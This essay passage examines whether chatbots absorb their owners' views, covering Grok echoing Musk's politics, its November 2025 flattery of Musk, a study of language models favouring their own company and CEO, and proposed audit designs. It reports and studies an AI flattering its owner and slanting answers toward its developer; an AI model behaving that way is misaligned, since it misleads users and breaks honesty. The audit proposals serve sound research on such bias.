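Even if nobody intended Grok to copy Musk's political opinions, any slant this caused was owner-driven, because a neutral owner would not have left a long public record of such opinions to copy. It wasn't owner direction, though, because on this account nobody told Grok to copy them. Musk's complaints about particular answers, followed by changes to the prompt, are better evidence of direction.

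The wording of these questions also affects audits, because asking "What do you think?" could trigger a search for the owner's views, while requesting an essay might not. The Swedish writing tasks didn't usually ask for the model's opinion and came a year after xAI changed the prompt, so Grok's answers to them probably have another cause.

### Flattery in November 2025

In November 2025, Grok told users on X that Musk was among the greatest minds in history and was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk replied that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him.

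Users try to trick chatbots and share the funniest results, so viral answers can't show how often Grok flattered Musk in ordinary conversations. A fair test would ask several chatbots the same questions many times, both about Musk and about the heads of other companies.

Some favouritism towards a model's own company may be normal. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names next to each. The models mostly paired the good words with their own names, companies and chief executives, and the bad words with those of their competitors.

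The preference depended on which chatbot the model identified as. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's for 98 percent of the words, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Through the developer interface, where the model didn't reliably identify itself, the figure was 53 percent. It rose to 94 percent when the researchers added a line saying the model was ChatGPT, and fell below 1 percent when the line said it was Gemini.

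Grok's system prompt names xAI, so ordinary self-preference could explain some of its warmth towards Musk without any order from him. But the word task doesn't show that this preference is strong enough to make a chatbot claim that its company's leader is fitter than a professional athlete. The task forces a choice, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every word.

Researchers could measure how much more Grok favors Musk than other chatbots favor their own companies' leaders. Suppose Grok rates Musk 3 points higher than other companies' chatbots do, and rates the heads of other AI companies half a point higher than chatbots with no connection to them do. Subtracting the half point, which reflects how Grok rates AI executives in general, leaves a bonus of 2.5 points for Musk. If ChatGPT gives Sam Altman about the same bonus, and Claude gives one to Dario Amodei, Grok's bonus for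 Musk needs no special explanation. A much larger bonus for Musk would suggest a cause particular to xAI, either in Grok's training or in its instructions.

### Why there are few tests of other leaders

Lehr and colleagues tested whether models favour their companies' chief executives, but not whether they adopt the executives' politics. Tests of political agreement have concentrated on Musk, partly because he posts about party politics every day and has said what he wants changed in Grok. Most other AI executives say little in public about abortion or immigration, so a researcher would have to code them as 0 on most issues, leaving almost no variation in their opinions for the regression to use.

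The test can also miss an owner's influence because it measures how far a chatbot deviates from other companies' products, most of which lean left. If an owner with conventional Silicon Valley views pushed a chatbot towards those same positions, its deviation would be close to zero. A deviation near zero is therefore weak evidence that such an owner has no influence.

Business interests could provide a better test of these companies, but the companies often have the same interests. For example, every large developer benefits if courts let it train on copyrighted text. Gilens and Hertzman could use newspapers whose owners had no television stations as a comparison, but no commercial chatbot offers a similar comparison. A model from a non-profit institute, such as OLMo 3, is probably the closest equivalent, although it differs from the commercial products in many other ways.

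Some issues do divide the companies, such as SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024 that would have imposed safety rules on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A researcher could ask each company's chatbot to write about the bill and check whether the balance of arguments for and against it matches the company's position. The researcher could then repeat the test after telling each model that a different company built it, which would help separate the effect of the company's name from what the model learned in training.
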